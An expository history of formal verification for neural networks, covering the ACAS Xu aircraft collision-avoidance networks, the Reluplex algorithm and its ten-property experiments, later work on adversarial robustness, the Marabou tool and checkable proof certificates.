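# Clark Barrett, Guy Katz and Mykel Kochenderfer: verifying neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

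## How the collaboration formed, 2013 to 2017

Neural network verification means proving that every input in a stated set gives an output in a stated set, or finding an input that does not. Clark Barrett, Guy Katz and Mykel Kochenderfer took it up at Stanford University for neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Barrett and Katz are computer scientists who build automated provers. Kochenderfer is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, and his group had trained the networks. They published a verification algorithm with two Stanford co-authors, David Dill and Kyle Julian. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported that the algorithm could handle networks roughly ten times larger than earlier methods could. In 2024 the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) gave all five its annual award for the work.

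### Kochenderfer and the ACAS Xu score table

Kochenderfer earned his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 2006, worked on airspace models and collision avoidance at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, according to his biography on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2015). Stanford University (2025) says his early work led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Large commercial aircraft must carry an older system, TCAS, which engineers developed in response to midair collisions.

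The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker chooses an action at each step, knows the situation only through imperfect sensors, and is penalized for bad outcomes, here collisions and needless alerts. They then score every action in every situation using dynamic programming, which works out the value of each action from the values of the situations it can lead to. On board, the system looks up the situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

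ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried it in flight tests in 2014. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder"
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the same line
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
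- the previous advisory, which helps keep the advice consistent from one second to the next

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores, and the developers cut the table by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly. The reduced table still had about 120 million points over the seven inputs, with five scores at each point, for a total of 600 million numbers and a little over 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware holds that easily, but Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explained that certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. They wanted a smaller representation that would run on older avionics, and judged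 that anything under 120 megabytes would do.

### From the table to a network

In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the table in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The team came from Stanford, Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their first method, "origami compression", folds together parts of the table that are nearly identical or mirror images. The most faithful version changed the best advisory at only 0.34 percent of grid points, but it still needed 813 megabytes. The most aggressive version needed 173 megabytes and changed the best advisory at almost 12 percent of points.

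The second method was a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in layers of nodes. Each node in a hidden layer (one between the inputs and the outputs) multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Here that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. A ReLU is *active* in the first case and *inactive* in the second. Training adjusts the weights and biases, over many passes through the data, until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

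Julian and his co-authors trained a network with six hidden layers to reproduce the table's scores. Its roughly 600,000 weights and biases occupy 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

In many situations the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error in the network's scores can swap them. When trained with the usual squared-error penalty, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. The researchers therefore penalized errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, and agreement on turns rose to 90 to 94 percent. Over the whole grid, the network's best advisory differed from the table's at about 2 percent of points.

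They then ran both versions through more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise. The network had about 18 percent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it was trained on, and slightly fewer alerts and reversals (switches from one turning direction to the other). The researchers attributed this to the network being a continuous function, which sometimes alerts a little earlier, whereas the table uses the nearest grid point, so its advice changes abruptly at the borders between cells. They cautioned that the encounter set concentrated on near misses, so the reduction in alerts might not hold in ordinary traffic.

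Julian and colleagues later reported that the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The system has one second between advisories and may have to handle 30 intruder aircraft, so they split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and used only the relevant one. The first set of 45 had about 25 percent more near mid-air collisions than the table over 10 million encounters. Two changes to the training data lowered the rate to just below the table's.

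| Probability per simulated encounter | Table, first test | Single network | Updated table, second test | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Alert | 0.5549 | 0.5313 | 0.6705 | 0.6513 |
| Reversal | 0.0074 | 0.0069 | 0.0270 | 0.0314 |

An early version of the 45 networks became the test case for Reluplex. Each had 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, because the choice of network fixes the other two. The aircraft researchers had split the task among several networks to save time in flight, but this probably helped the verification researchers as much, since verification gets steeply harder as the number of ReLUs grows.

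### Why simulation could not settle the matter

In the 2016 paper, Julian and colleagues acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about using a neural network in this role and left them for future work. A table with nearest-point lookup holds 120 million answers, and a computer can check them all. A network instead calculates an answer for every combination of real-valued distances, angles and speeds. Infinitely many untested inputs lie between any two that a simulation has tried, and the network may advise the wrong turn at one of them.

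Earlier research supported this worry, having found that slight changes to an input can make a trained network respond in unexpected and incorrect ways. A network could also have a low average collision rate over millions of encounters and still fail every time in some narrow class of approaches. Katz and colleagues concluded that 1.5 million simulated encounters could not prove the absence of faulty behavior in a continuous network. Julian and colleagues, in Kochenderfer's group, agreed in 2018 that simulations "are not enough" for a guarantee over all states, and named Reluplex as a possible way to get one.

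### Verification queries and SMT solvers

A verification query covers all inputs in a given range at once instead of sampling them. For example, a small network might have one input x and two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, the verifier checks whether any x in that range gives an output greater than 1. None does, so the result is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the property holds for every input in that range. If the limit were 0.5, the result would be SAT (satisfiable), with a violating input such as x = 0.8 as evidence.

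For ACAS Xu, a query might check whether any position of a nearby intruder approaching from the left leads to an advisory other than a strong right turn. Such queries are easy to write because the network's inputs are already meaningful quantities. Lindsey Kuper of Intel, who joined the project later, wrote in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (SysML 2018) that when a network takes in raw pixels, even stating the property to be proved may be much harder.

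Barrett and Katz brought to such questions programs called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define SMT as the problem of whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some theory, such as the arithmetic of real numbers. In the most common design, one component handles the logical choices and others, called theory solvers, handle the reasoning within each theory. Suppose a formula requires that x + y = 4, that y is at least 2, and that x is either at least 3 or at most 1. The logical component first tries "x is at least 3". The arithmetic solver finds that y would then be at most 1, which contradicts the requirement that y is at least 2. The logical component then tries "x is at most 1", and the arithmetic solver finds the solution x = 1, y = 3. One could instead translate everything into true-or-false variables,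 but Kuper noted in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) that the solver then no longer has access to simple facts, such as that 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3.

In principle, a neural network with ReLUs fits this scheme well. The weighted sums are linear arithmetic, and each ReLU is either active, with output equal to its input, or inactive, with output zero. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and existing solvers tended to get stuck working through them. Reluplex puts off choosing between active and inactive for as long as possible.

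### Barrett, Katz and Dill

Barrett had worked on such solvers since his student days. According to his Stanford University faculty profile, *Clark Barrett*, his 2003 dissertation there introduced the technique now known as SMT. That gives too much credit to one thesis, since CAV named 21 people, including Barrett and Dill, when it honored the founders of SMT in 2021. Barrett returned to Stanford in September 2016 after 14 years at New York University, according to the biography for his 2018 talk *Towards Formally Verified Deep Neural Networks*.

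David L. Dill had been Barrett's doctoral adviser, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. Dill, a Stanford professor known for the formal verification of hardware, protocols and software, retired in 2017, the year Reluplex appeared.

Katz received his doctorate in 2015 from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where David Harel advised him. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford in 2016 and 2017, hosted by Barrett, according to the Young Academy of Europe. The two also published a paper in 2016, with three other authors, on how SMT solvers can produce proofs of their answers; it did not deal with neural networks.

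### How the two groups came together

None of the five appears to have published an account of who approached whom. The paper describing the certification concerns came out in 2016, Barrett arrived that September, and Reluplex was public by February 2017, with an implementation and experiments on the 45 networks. Five months is a short time for that much work, so it probably began around Barrett's arrival or somewhat before.

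Several earlier ties could have made the introduction easier, though none proves how the project started. Dill had known Barrett since Barrett's doctorate and was already on the Stanford faculty. Barrett received a Stanford computer science degree in 2003, and so did Kochenderfer, according to Stanford's list of Kochenderfer's degrees. Neal Suchy, an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is thanked in both the 2016 compression paper and Reluplex.

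The division of labor is clearer, though part of it is inference. Stanford Engineering's news article on Reluplex, *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems*, described Barrett and Katz as the computer scientists and Kochenderfer's team as the developers of the networks. The references in Reluplex support this. The algorithm relies on a technique for managing case splits that Barrett had published with others in 2006, and the networks come from work that Julian and Kochenderfer had begun. Julian is the only person besides Kochenderfer who co-wrote both the compression papers and Reluplex, which suggests that he brought much of the practical knowledge of the networks to the project. Katz is listed first on Reluplex, presumably as the lead, and the other four follow in alphabetical order, which reveals little about their roles.

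Katz gave the closest thing to a first-hand description of the collaboration in the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (2017). He said that his side worked closely with the engineers who build such systems to learn which properties needed checking and how to speed up the checks, and that this part still required human input. A solver can determine whether a network ever advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder dead ahead, but only after someone who knows aircraft has decided to check for that.

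The FAA had sponsored the compression work. For Reluplex, Katz and colleagues acknowledged partial support from an Intel grant and thanked Suchy, Kuper and Tim King of Google for comments and support. They did not list the FAA as a funder, but Barrett said in his 2018 talk that both Intel and the FAA had supported the joint work. Kuper recalled that her co-authors had been working on Reluplex "since well before I got involved", so Intel did not start the project. The company did have its own use for the result. By July 2017, Katz and the Stanford team were also working with Intel on networks for autonomous cars, which Katz described as several scales larger than the ones for aircraft.

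## Reluplex, 2017: the algorithm and what it proved

Reluplex is short for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex method is a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds, and Katz and colleagues extended it to handle ReLUs. Earlier tools built for neural networks had worked on networks with at most about 20 hidden nodes, while each ACAS Xu network has 300.

### Why the problem is hard

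The simplex method can handle a network once the state of every ReLU is known, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states to try. Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to be fast in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

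The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the three parts of a clause. A small piece of network, which the proof calls a gadget, then computes

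y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three parts are 0, y is 0. If one is 1, y is 1. If two or three are 1, the expression inside the maximum is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and y is still 1. A second gadget computes 1 − x to handle "B is false". A last node adds up the y values of all n clauses, and the total equals n only if every clause holds. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever equals n therefore solves the puzzle.

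Both halves of the published proof had gaps. A network accepts any number between 0 and 1, so the proof needs another gadget to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the 2017 gadget accepts every value. That would ruin the translation, because with all inputs at ½, the three parts of every clause add up to 1.5, every y is 1, and even a contradictory puzzle seems to have a solution. Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

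The other gap was in the proof that solutions are quick to check. The original proof checked a solution by running the violating input through the network, but it did not rule out that this input might take an enormous number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the states of the ReLUs as the solution. Given those states, linear programming quickly finds a matching input of manageable length. The theorem therefore stands. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

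NP-completeness describes the worst case. SMT solvers often do well on problems that are intractable in theory, and Reluplex relies on this also being true of verifying neural networks.

### Repair first, split later

The simplex method keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable. It stores the equations in a table called the tableau, where each row expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the non-basic ones. An *update* changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. The method cannot change a basic variable directly, so it first performs a *pivot*, which rewrites the equations so that the variable swaps roles with a non-basic one.

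The search starts from values that satisfy the tableau but may break some bounds. It repairs one variable at a time, and each repair may push another variable out of bounds. If every variable ends up within its bounds, the values are a solution. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on can change in the direction needed to correct it without breaking their own bounds, there is no solution.

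Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input b and its output f, and temporarily allows f to differ from max(0, b). It first brings all variables within their bounds. It then looks for a pair that violates f = max(0, b) and changes one of the two variables to match the other. This may push another variable out of bounds, so the algorithm repairs the bounds again and repeats the process.

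Some pairs could need repair again and again without end, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and makes a case split when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One branch of the search then treats the ReLU as active and the other as inactive. In the worst case the algorithm splits on every ReLU, and each branch becomes an ordinary simplex problem, so the search always ends. Katz and colleagues also proved that, assuming exact arithmetic, the procedure is sound and complete, meaning that its answers are never wrong and it can always reach one.

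*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, builds on Reluplex's approach of letting ReLUs be temporarily inconsistent.

### A worked example

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on the small network described earlier, whose two hidden nodes compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and whose output y is their sum. They write that the output always equals the input, but the weights in their figure give |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative. This error does not affect the example, because the query is whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

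The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. For each equation, Reluplex adds a variable that equals the difference between the two sides and must be zero, so a broken equation shows up as a variable out of bounds. All variables start at 0.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
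| Pivot, raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Repair the ReLU by raising b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Pivot, raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Pivot, lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the solution. The algorithm found it with three pivots and one ReLU repair, and did not need to split.

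### Settling ReLUs without a split

Reluplex also uses the equations to tighten the bounds on its variables as it runs, which can fix a ReLU as active or inactive. The ReLU is active if its input b cannot be negative, and inactive if b cannot be positive. In the example, x lies between 0 and 1, so b₁ does too, while b₂ lies between −1 and 0. Tightening the bounds alone would have fixed both ReLUs before the search began.

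Most simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. It is worthwhile for neural networks because the solver need not split on any ReLU that tightening settles. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, tightening settled all the rest.

Tightening sometimes puts a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, which is a contradiction. The solver must then undo its last split, and often it can undo more. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, the last three did not contribute, so the solver discards them together instead of trying their other branches. SAT and SMT solvers had long used this technique, known as conflict analysis.

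### Comparisons with other solvers

The first experiment compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. Katz and colleagues wrote eight simple queries for two ACAS Xu networks, each testing whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Every solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved, of 8 | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
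| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

This lopsided result comes from a narrow test. All eight queries had solutions, so the test measured only how fast the programs find a solution, not how fast they prove that none exists. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, which is typically at least ten times slower than Reluplex's rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues cited this as one cause of the gap, along with the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs.

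Gurobi is the more informative comparison. It solved queries within a second when it could avoid case splits, but timed out on all the others. In September 2017 Dutta and colleagues argued that this optimization baseline was weak, and the Reluplex team's encoding of the ReLUs gives some reason to agree. The team encoded each ReLU with a pair of on/off variables and a "very large" constant M. Before it splits, an optimization solver lets such variables take fractional values, and with a large M the constraints then rule out almost nothing. If M is a million and both variables are one half, for example, a ReLU with an input of 0 can have an output of up to 500,000, when the true output is 0.

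In November 2017, Tjeng and Tedrake also used mixed-integer programming to verify image networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu. Their encoding replaces M with lower and upper limits calculated for each node. If a node's input lies between −1 and 1, the same half-and-half setting allows an output of at most 0.5. The encoding therefore matters a great deal, and the Gurobi column is not evidence that optimization solvers are unsuited to the task. Tjeng and Tedrake's program might still not have beaten Reluplex on the aircraft networks. Robustness queries about images cover a small neighborhood around one picture, where good bounds can settle many ReLUs in advance, whereas the aircraft properties range over many distances, speeds and angles.

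Another rival, Ehlers's solver Planet, appeared in May 2017. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes how Planet combines a modified SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices, with a linear programming tool. Planet assigns states to the ReLUs from the start and checks after each choice whether a solution is still possible. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), it handled larger problems than earlier work but timed out after four hours on difficult ones, such as finding how much noise an image can take before the network misclassifies it.

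Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and Planet are both versions of branch and bound, an older method that divides a problem into parts, calculates limits on what each part can contain, and discards the parts that cannot contain a violation. Planet's limits are tighter. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, Reluplex's limits allow an output of up to 1 when the input is 0, while Planet's allow up to 0.5. But Reluplex can find a violating input during its repairs, while Planet reports one only after it has assigned every ReLU. Bunel and colleagues combined the strengths of several methods into one that ran almost a hundred times faster than the previous best. Reluplex had made networks of this size tractable, but faster ways to verify them soon followed.

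### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The main experiment tested ten properties that the networks ought to have. Each network gives its lowest score to the advisory it considers best.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 109.6 for the 41 |
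| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder dead ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never the best option | 42 | all hold | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder dead ahead, flying the same way: "clear of conflict" is never the best option | 42 | all hold | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
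| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | holds | 27.7 |
| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

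Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5. The completed runs took about 244 hours. For property 1, it made about 1.5 million case splits over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. The average maximum depth of nested splits for each property was between 21 and 69, far below 300.

The 35 violations of property 2 mean that a network can rate "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five options when the intruder is slow and miles away. Katz and colleagues reported that this "was later determined to be acceptable behavior". All 36 networks in that test are used when the previous advisory was a turn, and they have a strong bias toward repeating it. That judgment may well be right, but the developers made it after seeing the result.

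When checking Property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original score table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

The exact definitions also show how limited the proofs are. Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second (about 41 miles per hour), while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more (about 780 miles per hour). If the ranges in property 7 are the full range of inputs, property 1 covers about one five-thousandth of the input space. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers all of it.

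Property 3 applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make much difference. Proving that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in this situation is a useful sanity check, but it offers little assurance that the aircraft would have avoided getting into it. Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, and none establishes closed-loop safety, meaning that the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter.

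### Local robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input can change the advice. A network is locally robust at a point, for a given δ, if no change of up to δ in any of the inputs alters its best advisory. The inputs are presumably rescaled first, since the same δ applies to inputs measured in feet, radians and feet per second.

They chose one network, five arbitrary points and five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points, the advice was the same for every input within 0.1. At the other two, it was stable within 0.025, but Reluplex found an input within 0.05 that changed it. Larger neighborhoods took far longer to check. At the slowest point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 4 hours for δ = 0.1.

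Checks around five points cover little of the input space, so the team also defined a global version, in which two copies of the network receive slightly different inputs and the solver checks whether their scores can differ by more than a set amount. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small neighborhood, so Reluplex could complete the check only for small networks.

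### Rounding errors

Reluplex calculates with floating-point numbers, which computers round to a fixed number of digits. A large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions would make each one much slower. But rounding errors build up and could in principle lead the solver to discard a branch that contains a violation.

As a safeguard, the program measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots by inserting the current values into the original equations. If the error exceeds one millionth, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one in a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues wrote that the safeguard increased their confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". Their soundness proof therefore covers the algorithm but not the program that produced the results.

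Rounding errors are a greater risk for UNSAT answers than for violations, because anyone can check a violation by running the input through the network. An UNSAT answer comes with no such evidence, so the 130 proofs depend on rounding errors not having changed the result. Nothing suggests that any of them is wrong, though other researchers later showed that rounding errors can make verifiers of this kind give wrong answers. To guard against such errors, Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 either repeating the critical calculations in exact arithmetic or having the solver produce a proof that a separate program could check.

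## Marabou, the survey and checkable proofs, 2017 to 2026

Katz, Barrett and Dill soon applied Reluplex to the computer security question of how small a change to an image can make a network misclassify it. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. Attack programs find one by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in whatever direction most favors the wrong answer. But if one attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) noted in a revised version of *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that researchers had broken seven of the defenses accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018. Their paper, first released as *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, used verification to test a defense against every possible attack at once.

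### The smallest change that fools a network

The method starts with an adversarial example from a standard attack. The example's distance from the original image is an upper limit on the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, and the lower limit starts at zero. Reluplex checks whether any adversarial example lies within a distance halfway between the limits. The upper limit falls if Reluplex finds one (SAT), and the lower limit rises if it proves that none exists (UNSAT). The search stops when the limits are less than 0.001 apart, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1.

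Carlini and his co-authors measured distance mainly as the largest change to any one pixel. They also tried the sum of all the changes, which requires absolute values. Reluplex could only handle ReLUs, so they wrote |x| as max(0, 2x) − x. This added one ReLU for each of the image's 784 pixels and made the search much slower.

Their network had fewer than 100 hidden nodes and recognized handwritten digits with 97 percent accuracy. They tried to make it misread each of ten images as each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases. With the largest-change measure, Reluplex finished 38 of them. In those 38, the changes found by the standard attack were within about 12 percent of the true minimum on average, but in many cases the smallest change was 30 or 40 percent below what the attack had found.

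They tested adversarial training, a defense that trains a network on attacked images with the correct labels. Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 cases on the defended network. In the 35 cases that it finished on both networks, the smallest change that fooled the network rose from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, a factor of 4.2. In 7 of the 35, the defense made the network easier to fool.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that the defense had made the network more robust "against all future attacks". This conclusion holds for the cases they completed, but those came from only ten images and one small network, and Reluplex timed out on most of the cases for the undefended version. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) called the work the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, but described the method as slow and unable to scale to large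 networks.

### Marabou

Reluplex was a proof of concept. In 2019 Katz and twelve co-authors, including Barrett, Kochenderfer, Dill and Julian, replaced it with a more general tool in *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. *Marabou 2.0*, by Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), describes the 2019 tool as a new implementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own linear programming engine. Besides ReLUs, the tool handled nodes that output the largest of several values, which are common in image networks. It could also read networks saved by TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, so users no longer had to convert them by hand.

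Marabou also reasons about the network as a whole. The small network from earlier outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so a solver that bounds them separately can only conclude that the network's output is at most 2. But on this range the first ReLU is at most (1 + x)/2 and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, which proves without any case splits that the network's output is at most 1.

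Marabou can use several processors by dividing a query into independent parts, then dividing the difficult parts again as processors become free. For networks with ten or fewer inputs, it now splits the input ranges by default. This suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs.

### The survey and a changing partnership

Barrett and Kochenderfer also worked together on a survey of the field, without Katz. Changliu Liu, Tomer Arnon, Christopher Lazarus and Christopher Strong wrote *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* with them, released it in 2019 and published the final version in 2021. It sorts the methods by three basic ideas:

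- **Reachability** methods calculate, layer by layer, which outputs a set of inputs can produce.
- **Optimization** methods treat the network as a set of constraints and look for values that satisfy them while violating the property.
- **Search** methods divide the problem into cases, usually in combination with reachability or optimization.

The survey classes Reluplex as a combination of search and optimization because it splits ReLUs into cases and uses the simplex method within each case. The survey team also wrote NeuralVerification.jl, a collection of short implementations of the methods in the Julia programming language. They wrote it for teaching, so its running times are a poor guide to the speed of the original tools.

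Katz moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2018, and Marabou became mainly a project of his group and Barrett's. Kochenderfer wrote another paper with both of them in 2021, on finding the inputs that maximize a network's output. *Marabou 2.0* has 17 authors, including Julian but not Kochenderfer. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists the Marabou team in that year's competition as Barrett, Katz and Haoze Wu, then at Stanford. Barrett and Kochenderfer still co-direct the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which helped fund Marabou 2.0.

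### Marabou 2.0

By 2024, Marabou had replaced Reluplex with DeepSoI as its default procedure. Reluplex repairs one inconsistent ReLU at a time, while DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being consistent and adjusts the values to reduce the total, making some choices at random. If the total reaches zero, the solver has found a violating input. If the solver cannot reduce it to zero, it splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex.

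Marabou 2.0 also reduced the computation needed for case splits. It adds extra variables for each ReLU before the search starts, so a split changes a bound instead of adding an equation. This cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. The new version supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear operation and has seven methods for calculating bounds across the whole network, of which the default comes from other groups' research.

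Wu and his co-authors compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four earlier applications, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. This test did not compare Marabou with rival tools.

The broader range of operations let researchers ask new kinds of questions. One group checked a robot's navigation network for infinite loops. They linked several copies of the network, so that each copy's decision determined the next copy's input, and checked whether the robot could return to where it started. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and researchers later saw such loops in the physical robot.

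### Rounding errors in "verified" networks

Marabou, like Reluplex, calculates with rounded numbers, so an UNSAT answer could be wrong. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can make verifiers of this kind give wrong answers. They looked for images that a verifier could only just prove robust, where a tiny error can change the answer. Near such images they found adversarial examples that the verifier had ruled out. They mainly tested the optimization-based verifier of Tjeng and his colleagues, not Marabou.

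Marabou has had soundness problems. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a bug that a rival team found in Marabou's competition version. On some image networks, Marabou passed the problem to the commercial optimizer Gurobi, which could report that no violating input existed when one was expected. They also list 403 Marabou answers as either incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, more than for any other tool. They do not separate the two kinds of failure in that total, so the number of false proofs is unclear.

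### How a proof certificate works

In 2022 Omri Isac, Barrett, Min Zhang and Katz responded to the soundness problem by having Marabou record a proof certificate for each UNSAT answer. The certificate is a tree that follows the solver's case splits, and each branch ends in a contradiction that a simple program can check.

Suppose the query is whether the small network above can output 1.1 or more. As before, b and f are each ReLU's input and output, so b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and the network's output y is f₁ + f₂. The whole-network bounds already answer this query, but one split on the first ReLU shows how the tree works.

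- **Active:** Here f₁ = b₁ = x, and x is not negative. Then b₂ is not positive, so f₂ = 0. The equations combine into y − f₂ − x = 0. But y is at least 1.1, f₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.1, which is a contradiction.
- **Inactive:** Here f₁ = 0. Since b₂ is at most 1, so is f₂. The equation y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 then has a left side of at least 0.1, which is again a contradiction.

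The certificate records which equations to combine and what to multiply each one by. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The certificate also records each bound that the solver derived from a ReLU, such as f₂ = 0 in the active branch, with a justification. The checker does not need to search, because it only goes through the tree, confirms these bounds, adds up the equations at the end of each branch and compares the result with the bounds.

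Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. For many of the others, no certificate was possible because the property was false. Results from the 2026 competition, which used the same 180 queries and six more, imply that at most 135 of the 180 properties hold. The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million branch endings, or about 13,000 per proof. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. Wu and colleagues describe the added running time as mild.

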